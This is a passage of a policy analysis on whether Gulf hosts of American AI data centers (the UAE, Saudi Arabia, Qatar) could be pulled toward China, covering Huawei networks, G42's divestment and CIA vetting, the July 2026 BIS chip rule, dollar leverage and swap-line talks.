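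Even Humain's promise is narrow. It covers only equipment from one supplier, so the company could commission a Chinese model less than a year later without breaking it. It also leaves open what would happen at sites where a partner, such as a phone operator, provides the network. Humain could lose its export license for breaking the promise if it is one of Washington's security conditions for the company's chips. But Washington has not published those conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise is more than a statement of intent.

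Emirati commitments seem to have similar limits. In *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (i24NEWS, 2026), Obaid AlZaabi, a political and AI analyst, says that Washington demanded exclusivity in AI and that "we picked the United States." G42 says it has cut its ties to Chinese suppliers, but Alibaba opened its second Dubai data center five months after the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled, and du and e& have continued to work with Huawei. If the UAE did agree to exclusivity, the agreement probably covers advanced AI computing and leaves the rest of the digital economy open to China.

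### Could Chinese equipment leak American secrets?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work, so Beijing could order Huawei to hand over any data it can access in a Gulf network. The core of a phone network records which phones are near which mast and which numbers they call. Those records could identify the engineers at an American data center and show when they work unusual hours. That would help a spy agency choose whom to recruit or predict an important training run.

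To steal a model over the phone network, a thief would first need an unencrypted copy from inside the data center, and supplying the local phone company does not provide one. The network would be fast enough to transfer the copy. Al Bawaba's *du and Huawei partner to deliver 10gbps network experience through 5G-A technology* (2026) reports that the two companies are working toward mobile speeds of 10 gigabits per second. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which a link of that speed could transfer in under half an hour.

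In the best-known accusation against Huawei equipment abroad, *Le Monde* reported in January 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters, where Huawei had supplied equipment, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it. There is no comparable public report about an American AI site in the Gulf. Removing Huawei equipment would not rule out Chinese spying. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, which became public in 2024, Chinese state hackers broke into AT&T, Verizon and other American operators, whose networks did not depend on Huawei.

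This evidence suggests that Chinese equipment in a phone network is a poor guide to the security of a separate AI campus. One company can keep the two apart. Ooredoo chose Huawei for its network core, but its AI cloud for Qatari government agencies and businesses will run on Oracle's technology, according to Oracle (2026). G42 also says it uses only Western hardware in its data centers. The separation is weakest where a campus connects to the outside world, because e& and du also provide the UAE's fixed lines. An assessor should ask which carrier serves the site, whose equipment handles the connection, and whether the American tenant encrypts all data before it leaves the building.

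### Could Beijing use essential services as leverage?

Even if the campus is separate from the phone network, China can still put pressure on the government that hosts both. Beijing could tell Chinese suppliers to withhold software updates, spare parts or engineers unless the host restricted American computing. Phones would probably keep working at first, while faults and security holes accumulated over weeks or months. A sabotaged software update could take effect within hours, but there is no public evidence that Huawei has prepared such an attack in the Gulf.

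A host could not remove Chinese equipment quickly enough to escape the threat. When Britain decided in July 2020 to take Huawei out of its 5G networks, it gave operators until the end of 2027. An AI confrontation would probably be over long before a Gulf state finished doing the same. A second supplier would help, since an operator that already runs Ericsson or Mavenir products has engineers who know them and may be able to shift some traffic to them.

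Beijing has a strong reason not to threaten to withhold technical support from a Gulf network, because every other country with Huawei equipment would then have a reason to replace it. No public evidence shows that China has made such a threat, but governments often make threats to each other privately, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

American pressure over Huawei is better documented. Washington raised the company's role in Emirati networks during talks on selling the UAE F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended those talks in December 2021 and kept Huawei. Even an offer as attractive as the F-35 was not enough to make the UAE remove the company. The episode does not prove that the UAE valued Huawei more than the jets, because its stated objections were cost, technical requirements and limits on how it could use the aircraft.

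### Would a Chinese fallback make a break with Washington cheaper?

A host is more likely to defy the United States if it can replace what it would lose. Chinese clouds could take over some ordinary business services but would be a poor substitute for large AI clusters. Huawei's entire Egyptian offer was 2,008 chips, about 6 percent of the number of Nvidia chips that Washington approved for Humain in November 2025. Saudi decision-makers also may not want a Chinese substitute. Zhuang's *'Saudi priorities' steering science and tech cooperation with China, report says* cites a 2023 Carnegie Endowment report that found a strong preference among Saudi elites for Western partners in science and technology.

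Open models are a more credible fallback. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that an American strategy built on chips may struggle to counter powerful, cheap Chinese models. Nobody can withdraw weights that a Gulf government has already downloaded, whereas an American company can cut off a customer that reaches its model over the internet. Open models can also run on few chips. At one byte per parameter, humain-m3 needs about 430 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a single server with eight current Nvidia chips, although serving a whole country would take many such servers.

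Open models are a limited fallback because the best of them trail the leading American ones. They could keep a ministry or a bank working but would not put the host at the forefront of AI. Open models also come from outside China. Humain has agreed to develop models with the French company Mistral, so a host that gave up Chinese models would still have alternatives to American ones.

Open models also make American chips more valuable to a host that seizes them. Encryption may keep the host from using the tenant's model, but once the host's engineers had the cluster working, they could load an open Chinese model onto it the same day.

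## Whether G42's break with China is real

To get American chips, the Abu Dhabi company G42 gave up its Chinese investments and appears to have removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment from its systems. But the investments went to another firm under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42. Washington made G42 choose between American chips and its Chinese ties, then tried to verify the choice, so the case is good evidence of how a Gulf host responds to such pressure.

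### The ties Washington objected to

Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that traced the company's Chinese links through corporate records. G42's Chinese-born chief executive, Peng Xiao, studied in the United States and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, an American software company. In 2015 Xiao began running Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. Two years later Pegasus agreed to develop smart-city and public safety technology with Huawei.

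G42 had even closer ties to China. Huawei supplied it with servers and other data center equipment, and Huawei engineers "moved freely" through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites, according to *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, a magazine profile reposted unofficially by Wildcats and Black Sheep. In 2020 G42 announced a Covid testing laboratory with the Chinese genomics company BGI. It also opened two subsidiaries in China under a former executive of Yitu, an AI company that Washington had sanctioned. G42's $10 billion investment fund, 42XFund, had an office in Shanghai and took a $100 million stake in ByteDance in 2023.

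In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials had warned G42 about Chinese espionage. The officials feared that China was using the company to obtain advanced AI technology and perhaps Americans' genetic data. The CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao, according to Fortune (2023).

By then Washington had been pressing Abu Dhabi for months. The Wall Street Journal described the campaign in July 2026, and Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided* summarizes it in detail. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42. They had also discussed blacklisting the company, which would have cut it off from American technology. In August Nvidia disclosed that it now needed licenses to sell its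 best chips to some Middle Eastern countries.

In December 2023, Xiao announced that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware, saying, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). He said that American partners required the break, and also that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain." G42 therefore appears to have followed the better technology, so its choice in 2023 is weak evidence of what it would do if Chinese chips caught up.

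### Microsoft's money and the first chips

In early 2024 Xiao said that "all of our China investments that were previously made are already divested," according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. The company also said its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with 42XFund's purchase of the ByteDance stake in 2023 and with G42's work with Huawei, which it was still winding down that December. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department in January 2024 that G42 still had "active relationships with blacklisted entities". G42 categorically denied the letter's allegations, according to SpaceWar.

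Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal came with a binding assurance agreement between the companies and their governments, which gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

The chips took longer, and American operators got them first. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that the Biden administration had licensed it to bring the equivalent of 21,500 older A100 chips to the UAE. The first license under the UAE's May 2025 chip agreement included no chips for G42, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42 itself in November 2025, almost two years after Xiao promised to drop Huawei. Washington therefore had time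 to watch G42's conduct before approving the chips, which the company wanted most.

### How to check a divestment

A company can truthfully say it has divested from China and still keep its ties there. The questions in this table help show whether a company has cut those ties, and they apply equally to Saudi or Qatari firms.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the assets? | A named buyer, at a published price | A buyer the company will not name |
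| Who controls the buyer? | People with no tie to the seller | The seller's chairman or parent company |
| Which equipment did the company remove? | An itemized list that inspectors can check against the racks | A total value or a general promise |
| Who inspects? | Independent engineers who choose when and where to look | The company itself, or a partner that profits from the deal |
| What would the company lose by cheating? | Something it will still need in several years | Little, because it already has what it wanted |

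G42 does worst on the second question. Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund, including its stakes in units of ByteDance and the Chinese retailer JD.com. Lunate is part of International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. The sheikh's private firm, Royal Group, owns most of IHC and is also G42's parent company. The Circuit's *Lunate’s $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse* also traces Lunate's ownership to Royal Group, but through a different intermediate company.

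G42 formed 42XFund with Abu Dhabi Growth Fund, which belonged to ADQ, a state investor that Sheikh Tahnoon also chaired, according to PE Insights. Lunate later absorbed Abu Dhabi Growth Fund too.

What happened to individual holdings is less clear. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, cited a February 2024 report that G42 had sold all its Chinese stakes, including ByteDance. Five months after that report, Bloomberg still listed ByteDance among the fund's holdings and named no outside buyer. The sale may therefore have been a transfer within the sheikh's group, though public reports neither confirm nor rule this out.

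Moving the shares out of G42 reduces contact between Chinese companies and the people who run the chips. It does not reduce Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interest in China, because he controls both firms. But at $100 million, that interest is only 0.04 percent of IHC's $250 billion value, so Beijing could hardly sway him by threatening to freeze it.

The transfer is more useful as evidence of how G42 keeps its promises. Bloomberg's sources questioned whether it fit the spirit of the company's secret deal with the Biden administration, but it was unclear what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether G42 broke its promise, used a loophole or did what Washington had accepted.

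### The CIA officer's assessment

The claim that G42 removed its Huawei equipment is better supported, because American officials could check it in person. In 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether Washington could trust Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 with advanced technology. Gannon worked under embassy cover as the agency's station chief and spent more than six months telling the sheikh what the company had to change. G42 later said it had removed the $150 million of Huawei equipment and had let Americans check its data centers and staff, according to NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026). Estevez had also concluded after a visit that the company was keeping its commitments.

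Gannon's method makes it hard to tell whether G42 ended its contacts with China or hid them better. Nasha Niva recounts that when American intelligence contradicted one of Xiao's promises, Gannon passed a hint to G42 or to Emirati officials, and the problem soon disappeared. Each hint also gave the company an idea of what American spies could see. To find out whether G42 was really ending the contacts, an inspector would withhold some findings and check later whether the company had corrected those as well.

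The assessment divided the Biden administration. Supporters of cooperation argued that refusing the UAE would push it toward Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post. Critics thought Gannon had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped Washington overlook signs of continuing Chinese ties. Some White House officials who favored a deal distrusted the CIA's analysts and asked for Gannon's personal opinion instead. His view is therefore best treated as one well-informed opinion, not as the agency's finding. Gannon left the CIA in 2025 and now introduces American businesspeople to Emirati officials.

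Other inspectors are not fully independent either. Microsoft has the right to audit G42 but has also invested $1.5 billion in it. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to the outside compliance checks that Washington wanted, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, but their results are not public. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who called G42's monitoring system voluntary, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

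Democrats at that hearing questioned the administration's independence. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Xiao later joined World Liberty's board, according to *American National Security For Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats. Helberg denied that the investment had won the UAE its chips, and no investigation has found improper conduct. The financial tie still makes Washington's approvals weaker evidence that G42 was strictly vetted.

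Chinese state media drew the opposite lesson from the Wall Street Journal's story. Global Times' *无孔不入的间谍！* (2026) argues that American spies found only ordinary business, and that G42 got its chips after replacing Chinese equipment with products from the American company Cisco. It concludes that "national security" is a pretext for unfair competition. American companies did gain from the change, and a commercial motive may have contributed. But the claim that the spies found nothing unusual conflicts with Nasha Niva's account, in which intelligence repeatedly contradicted Xiao's assurances.

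Beijing is not known to have punished the UAE for G42's break with China, which made the choice easier for G42. The company gave up Huawei when China only complained, and it might act differently if China threatened Emirati trade.

### The missile report

The most serious allegation against G42 is that it gave Huawei technology that the Chinese military used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned this in 2022. The technology included software that optimizes a missile's flight, according to Middle East Eye. American officials believed the technology would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

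G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and even FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a think-tank brief that urges tougher controls, describes G42's role as unconfirmed. It is unclear whether G42 knew that the military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. A breach of export law would be more likely if the technology was American, as the Senate Democrats' report says but the press accounts do not.

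The intelligence behind the allegation dates from 2022, before G42 announced the end of its work with Huawei in December 2023. If the report is true, it shows how much damage the old relationship did, but it is not evidence that G42 broke its later promise.

An inspector can confirm that Huawei's servers have left a G42 building, but copying software removes nothing that an inspector would find missing. The $150 million figure for the equipment therefore doesn't establish whether G42 has stopped exchanging knowledge with China. Records of file transfers, staff contacts and joint projects would be better evidence, but none are public.

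The Foundation for Defense of Democracies urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licenses. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42 25 days after the Financial Times story.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

The BIS rule that exempts G42 from individual chip licenses took effect eight months later, on July 10, 2026. In the Federal Register text it works in four steps:

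1. BIS took the UAE out of two groups of restricted countries, D:3 (chemical and biological goods) and D:4 (missile technology), and put it in A:5, a favored group that includes many American allies.
2. That move alone would have opened chip sales to most buyers in the UAE, because BIS was enforcing its worldwide license requirement mainly for countries in certain D groups. BIS therefore kept a separate requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE.
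3. BIS then exempted everyone on its list of approved entities (the Emirati agencies, G42, Core42 and the eight American companies), but only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list.
4. BIS gave G42 and Core42 an end date of April 6, 2027. The other approvals have none.

G42's approval is also narrower than the others. It covers chips and related computing equipment, while the government agencies and American companies can also use an exemption for some military and dual-use goods. The agencies' approval does not extend to state-owned corporations. Companies can apply to BIS to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also promises to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies.

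The option of becoming American companies instead of reapplying appears only in the explanation that accompanies the rule. Under the binding text, both approvals expire automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so a change of ownership alone would apparently not preserve them.

BIS justifies the rule by citing the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran in 2026), its investment in the United States and its export controls. The text does not discuss G42's former Chinese partners, so the rule should not count as a judgment on whether G42 has broken with China. According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the Iran war began.

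*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. The export rule is better at stopping shipments than rentals. If G42 sold a chip to a Chinese company, the chip would have an unapproved end user. But a customer who rents the same chip over the internet never receives it, and American export law has generally treated such rentals as a service. The main safeguard against renting to Beijing is G42's own monitoring system.

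### Would American owners make G42 more reliable?

G42 began looking for American owners soon after the rule appeared. In July 2026 it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By early September its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarizes. Another option was forming a new company based in the United States. G42 had not made a final decision and would not comment on confidential discussions.

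Much depends on what BIS accepts as a US company. A new holding company in Delaware could be American on paper while Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled it, just as he kept control of 42XFund after it moved to Lunate. An assessor should find out who would appoint the board, who could dismiss the chief executive and whether the Emirati shareholders would keep a veto. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, so American investment alone has not settled the question.

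Real American majority ownership would help most against covert misuse, because the new owners could decide which customers use the chips, read the monitoring records and replace managers who hid something. They would still depend on local power and cables, but seizing the site would mean seizing American property, which might make the host government hesitate.

A sale would also reduce Washington's leverage over G42. TNW argues that G42 finds American ownership attractive because, unlike a license, it would not need renewing. If BIS accepted the sale as permanent, the April deadline would no longer give the company a reason to cooperate.

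### What leverage remains once the chips are installed?

American pressure worked on G42 because the company needed chips that Washington controlled and that it could not get elsewhere. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the first 35,000 chips were worth about $1.75 billion, more than ten times as much as the Huawei equipment G42 gave up. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, reportedly told Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out". Washington's demand was also narrower than in the F-35 talks, since only one company had to change suppliers.

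Most of that leverage is intact in late 2026. The full five-gigawatt campus would need about 2.5 million chips at the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, and the two finished buildings can hold about 100,000. Even if G42 fills both buildings before its approval expires, 96 percent of the chips will still be undelivered. That share would drop to 20 percent if four of the five gigawatts were running.

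The April deadline also leaves a gap, because Emirati government agencies can keep buying chips without a license after G42's approval ends. They could not pass the chips to G42, which would no longer be an approved user, but they could run them themselves. BIS would have to amend the list to stop them.

The rule does not require G42 to return chips or turn them off when its approval expires. Washington could still blacklist the company, but the loss of spare parts would take months to have much effect. It could also target G42's property in the United States, where Core42 leased 20 megawatts of data center capacity in Minneapolis in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). That would hurt G42 sooner, but the Minneapolis site has only a tenth of the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

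If AI began improving much faster, new chips would become more valuable, so a threat to withhold them from the UAE would be more serious. But the chips already in Abu Dhabi would also become more valuable as the models running on them improved, so the UAE would gain more by seizing them. Which effect is stronger depends on how long the UAE expects the crisis to last.

If chips last five years, for example, a full campus needs 500,000 replacements a year, which Washington could withhold. That threat would be enormous over a decade, but in a three-month confrontation the UAE would go without only about 125,000 chips, or 5 percent of the campus.

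## Oil sales, investment and access to dollars

China buys far more Gulf energy than the United States does, but the host countries' currencies, reserves and foreign savings depend on the dollar. Beijing could reduce a host country's income over weeks or months, while Washington could stop most of that country's dollar payments within hours. In April 2026 Emirati officials in Washington raised the idea of a dollar credit line and warned that a dollar shortage might force the UAE to sell oil for Chinese yuan.

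### How much each host depends on each power

The figures in the table predate the war, and the shares are rough estimates. The totals for trade with China come from Chinese customs data.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy sold to China | 900,000 barrels of crude a day in one month of autumn 2025 | 1.6 million barrels of crude a day in 2024 | 18 million tonnes of liquefied gas in 2024 |
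| Share of the host's exports of that fuel | About a quarter | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| Goods trade with China, 2024 | $102 billion | $107 billion | Over $20 billion |
| Goods trade with the US | $39 billion in 2025 | $26 billion in 2024 | $6 billion in 2024 |
| Investment promised to the US | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion | $500 billion over ten years |
| Fixed exchange rate per dollar | 3.6725 dirhams | 3.75 riyals | 3.64 riyals |

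The Emirati oil figure comes from Oil Price's *China's oil imports surge as Middle East flows hit new highs* (2025), which reports that China's monthly purchases had nearly doubled in a year. The United States bought only 490,000 barrels a day from all the Gulf producers, including Iraq, in 2025, according to Zawya.

American trade with the UAE consists mostly of American exports. The UAE bought $31.4 billion of American goods in 2025 and sold the US about $7.6 billion, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors* (2026). A US tariff would therefore do the UAE little harm.

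Existing holdings are a better measure of dependence than investment pledges, because governments announce pledges for political effect and can count purchases they would have made anyway. According to Responsible Statecraft's *UAE's dollar swap threats show how brittle these US alliances can be*, the UAE's dollar assets exceed its dollar debts by roughly $1 trillion, and Gulf sovereign funds still hold overwhelmingly American and European assets. The funds also invest in China, but on a smaller scale. In August 2024, Saudi Arabia's fund signed memorandums with Chinese financial institutions for up to $50 billion, about a twentieth of what the kingdom has promised the United States.

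All three currencies are pegged to the dollar, meaning each central bank promises to exchange local money for dollars at a fixed rate. To keep that promise, the bank needs enough dollars for everyone who might want them. It also has to follow American interest rates, since savers would otherwise move their money to whichever currency paid more. When the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) raised its rate by a quarter point in September 2026, the UAE and Saudi Arabia did the same that day, according to TradeArabia's *Gulf central banks raise rates after Fed hike* (2026).

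### Which tie could be cut faster?

Most international dollar payments pass through accounts at American banks, and the US Treasury can order those banks to block a customer. In February 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. If Washington did the same to a Gulf state, its importers would struggle to pay for food and machinery, and its residents would rush to change their savings into dollars that its central bank could no longer supply.

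A Chinese boycott would work more slowly, because tankers already at sea would probably still deliver and the host could offer later cargoes to India, Japan or South Korea. If China stopped buying 900,000 barrels a day from the UAE when oil cost $70 a barrel, the UAE would lose about $5.7 billion over three months without another buyer, or about $400 million if it resold all the oil at a discount of $5 a barrel. Qatar would find it harder to redirect its gas, which needs special ships and import terminals. A boycott would also hurt China, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE together supply over a fifth of its imported crude.

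The war gave some evidence of how long a host country can manage without oil income. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut Emirati sales to nearly all customers, a much greater loss than a Chinese boycott would cause. The dirham's peg to the dollar held, and the Central Bank of the UAE's *Monthly Statistical Bulletin* (2026) puts its reserves at 947 billion dirhams ($258 billion) at the end of July. That was down from $302 billion in February, partly because the central bank stopped counting shares from March. On the new definition, reserves fell by about $19 billion, or 7 percent, between the end of March and the end of July. Beijing therefore seems to have little power over the UAE as an oil customer in a confrontation that lasts a few months.

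Washington's financial measures could take effect quickly enough to matter in an AI confrontation, unlike a ban on new chips. But freezing the dollar assets of a Gulf state that hosts American forces would be an extreme step, and it would give every other government a reason to move its savings out of dollars. Washington might do it if the state passed a model's weights to China, but would be much less likely to do it over a power cut that the state blamed on a heat wave. The Treasury could instead threaten secondary sanctions against a single bank or company, which would be easier to impose and reverse.

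### The swap-line request of April 2026

In a swap line, two central banks agree to lend each other their currencies. If the UAE drew $10 billion, it would hand over 36.7 billion dirhams as security, and on a fixed date each side would return the amount it had received, with the UAE also paying interest. The Federal Reserve has standing lines with only five other central banks, those of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area (Fitzgerald, 2026, *What are currency swap lines and how do they work?*). The Treasury can also offer swaps from its Exchange Stabilization Fund without asking Congress, as it did for Argentina in 2025.

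The UAE was itself extending credit when it approached Washington about a swap line. On April 8, 2026, it gave Bahrain a five-year swap line of 20 billion dirhams, or $5.4 billion (Central Bank of the UAE, *CBUAE and CBB Sign AED 20 billion AED/BHD Currency Swap Agreement*, 2026). The following week, the UAE's central bank governor, Khaled Mohamed Balama, raised the idea of an American line with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve officials in Washington. The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks on April 19. The Emiratis had avoided the worst economic effects of the war but feared that investors might pull out their money, according to a summary of the Journal's report (Mijares Torres, *UAE in talks with U.S. for possible financial lifeline, WSJ says*, 2026). They had not made a formal request.

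In the same talks, Emirati officials pointed out that the United States had started the war and said they might have to sell oil in yuan or other currencies if dollars ran short, according to Ma (2026), in *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*. Any large producer's move away from the dollar would worry Washington, because oil priced in dollars gives other countries a reason to hold them.

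The New Arab's *Trump weighs UAE currency swap as Abu Dhabi hints at yuan option* (2026) reports that President Trump said on April 21 he was considering a currency swap with the UAE, though he was "surprised" that it would need help because "they are really rich". The next day Bessent told senators that "many of our Gulf allies" had requested swap lines, according to Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026). On May 4 the Emirati trade minister confirmed the talks and described the arrangement as membership of an elite group, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE in talks with US for currency swap line to boost trade* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced a signed agreement since.

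A Treasury swap would have added little to the UAE's own resources. The Treasury fund that would have financed it is worth about $218 billion, according to Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* (2026), but Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps (2026), in *What swap, Gulf?*, count only about $43 billion of that as readily available. If Argentina and Mexico drew the full amounts they are allowed under existing arrangements, $20 billion and $9 billion, about $14 billion would remain for the UAE, equal to roughly 5 percent of the UAE's reserves.

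The UAE also had an easier way to get cash. In OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026), former Treasury official Mark Sobel notes that the country could lend its US government bonds to the Federal Reserve for dollars under an existing program. He concludes that the UAE wanted a public sign of American support.

### Drift towards China, or bargaining with Washington?

The case that the UAE is drifting toward China rests partly on timing. Abu Dhabi's crown prince visited Beijing around the time of the Washington talks and returned with dozens of trade and investment agreements. President Xi Jinping told him that the two countries should "enhance cooperation" in energy, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The UAE already had a swap line with China's central bank that it could have built on.

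But yuan would do little to relieve a dollar shortage. A central bank can't defend a dollar peg with yuan unless it can sell them for dollars, and China restricts the flow of money across its borders. The UAE could spend yuan on Chinese goods and save its dollars for other uses, but that would help only slightly. The warning is therefore more convincing as pressure on Washington than as an economic plan.

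The UAE's later conduct also fits bargaining better. On April 28 it announced that it would leave OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, which freed it from joint production cuts like the one that angered Washington in October 2022. Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps observe that the United States and the UAE both want more oil on the market, and they do not rule out a link between the exit and the swap. But the exit is ambiguous evidence, because the UAE may also use the extra oil to sell more to China. A clearer sign of bargaining is that the UAE is not known to have switched its oil sales to yuan, even though Washington had not publicly granted the swap line. This evidence would be stronger if the feared dollar shortage had occurred.

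EnterpriseAM interprets the yuan talk as an attempt to gain leverage in negotiations over AI chips, air defenses and fighter jets. The UAE got easier chip rules in July, but no public evidence connects them to the swap talks. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations gave Axios a different but compatible explanation, saying the Emiratis wanted to show they were unhappy about bearing the costs of an American decision without adequate consultation or compensation.

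The government was probably also being cautious. The central bank's lending rose from nothing in February to 31 billion dirhams ($8.4 billion) in March, a figure that includes emergency support for banks. Most of this had been repaid by the end of June. Total bank deposits kept growing, from 3.40 trillion dirhams in February to 3.51 trillion in July, so there was no general flight of money. But the government could not have known this in April, so it had good reason to arrange help before it needed it.

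The evidence favors bargaining and caution over a drift toward China. That is only partly reassuring for American companies with chips in Abu Dhabi. The UAE was fighting on the American side, yet it used a Chinese alternative to demand more for its support when an American war became expensive. In an AI confrontation it could bargain with the data centers as well, perhaps by asking for more chips or a firmer defense commitment in return for keeping them running. Washington could meet such a demand more easily than it could reverse a change of sides, but negotiations take time, and a delay of a few weeks might matter.

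Abu Dhabi also made a financial concession to Iran while Iran was attacking it. In June it agreed to unlock billions of dollars for Tehran, according to four sources cited in *Exclusive-UAE to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, sources say* (Mills, Rashad and Ghaddar, 2026). The same month Bessent said that money from Iranian accounts would pay for damage to Gulf allies, according to Al-Monitor's *Bessent says Iran's frozen assets will pay for Gulf damage, Hormuz tolls* (2026). An assessor should find out whether Washington approved the Emirati decision. If it did not, the episode is a better warning than the yuan remark, because it would show the UAE yielding to an American adversary that was attacking it.

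### Can the hosts still pay for AI?

The UAE can probably still afford its plans. At $50,000 each, the 2.5 million chips for the full five-gigawatt campus would cost about $125 billion. That is around 6 percent of the more than $2 trillion that Emirati sovereign funds hold, and the UAE would spread the cost over several years. But the UAE also needs money for repairs, new missile defenses and its $1.4 trillion investment pledge to the United States, which averages $140 billion a year. The embassy said in June that investment was ahead of its first-year target.

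The redesign after Iran's attacks and the limits on chip licenses seem more likely than a lack of money to have caused the delays so far. The embassy said in June that the campus's first 500 megawatts would come online by the end of 2026, but by December only the buildings for 200 megawatts were complete.

Geography determined how much income each state could keep during the blockade. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pipe part of their crude to ports outside the strait, and higher prices made up for some of the sales they lost. Qatar has no such route for its liquefied gas, so a closed strait stops its main source of income. But its sovereign fund is many times larger than the $20 billion AI venture with Brookfield, so Qatar could pay its share from savings. It might have to sell foreign assets to do so while repairing its economy.

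Saudi Arabia has less money available for data centers than its oil income suggests. Humain's target of 1.9 gigawatts would require about $48 billion of chips on the same assumptions. The kingdom's sovereign fund has over $900 billion, but most of that is in Saudi companies and construction projects that it can't sell quickly. Humain's decision to borrow for chips and grid connections in November 2026 is consistent with this shortage of ready cash. If money became tighter, Humain would probably delay its later sites first, and it would depend more on rent from American customers to repay its loans. That would give the kingdom another reason to keep those customers' chips running.

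## BRICS, the SCO and mBridge as insurance against sanctions

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all have ties to organizations that China helps to lead, and the UAE's central bank also belongs to mBridge, a payment network that bypasses American banks. A government that feared an American freeze on its dollars might want these ties as insurance. But at best they would let the UAE keep buying Chinese goods for a few months, and they would not release any frozen savings.

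### What each state has joined

BRICS is a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders meet every year and decide by consensus, and members have no duty to defend one another. In August 2023 the group invited six more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia but not Qatar, according to Qatar News Agency's *The BRICS Group Announces New Members, Expanding Its Reach* (2023). The UAE has been a member since January 2024.

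Saudi Arabia neither accepted nor declined its invitation to join BRICS, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Saudi state television reported in January 2024 that the kingdom had joined, then deleted the reports. The commerce minister said that month that "we have not yet officially joined BRICs", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has not yet joined BRICS — minister*. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Expanded BRICS Calls for Global Institutional Reform at New Delhi Summit* still lists the kingdom among the group's countries, but the Saudi foreign minister attended that summit in September 2026 on behalf of "an invited state", according to Al Yaum's *نيابة عن ولي العهد.. وزير الخارجية يصل الهند لترؤس وفد المملكة في قمة بريكس* (2026). Riyadh's wording is the better guide to its status, because only Riyadh can accept the invitation.

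China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) in 2001, mainly to cooperate on border security and counterterrorism. All three Gulf hosts became dialogue partners in 2022 and 2023, which let them attend some meetings but not vote. In September 2025 the SCO merged its dialogue partners and observers into a single category of partners.

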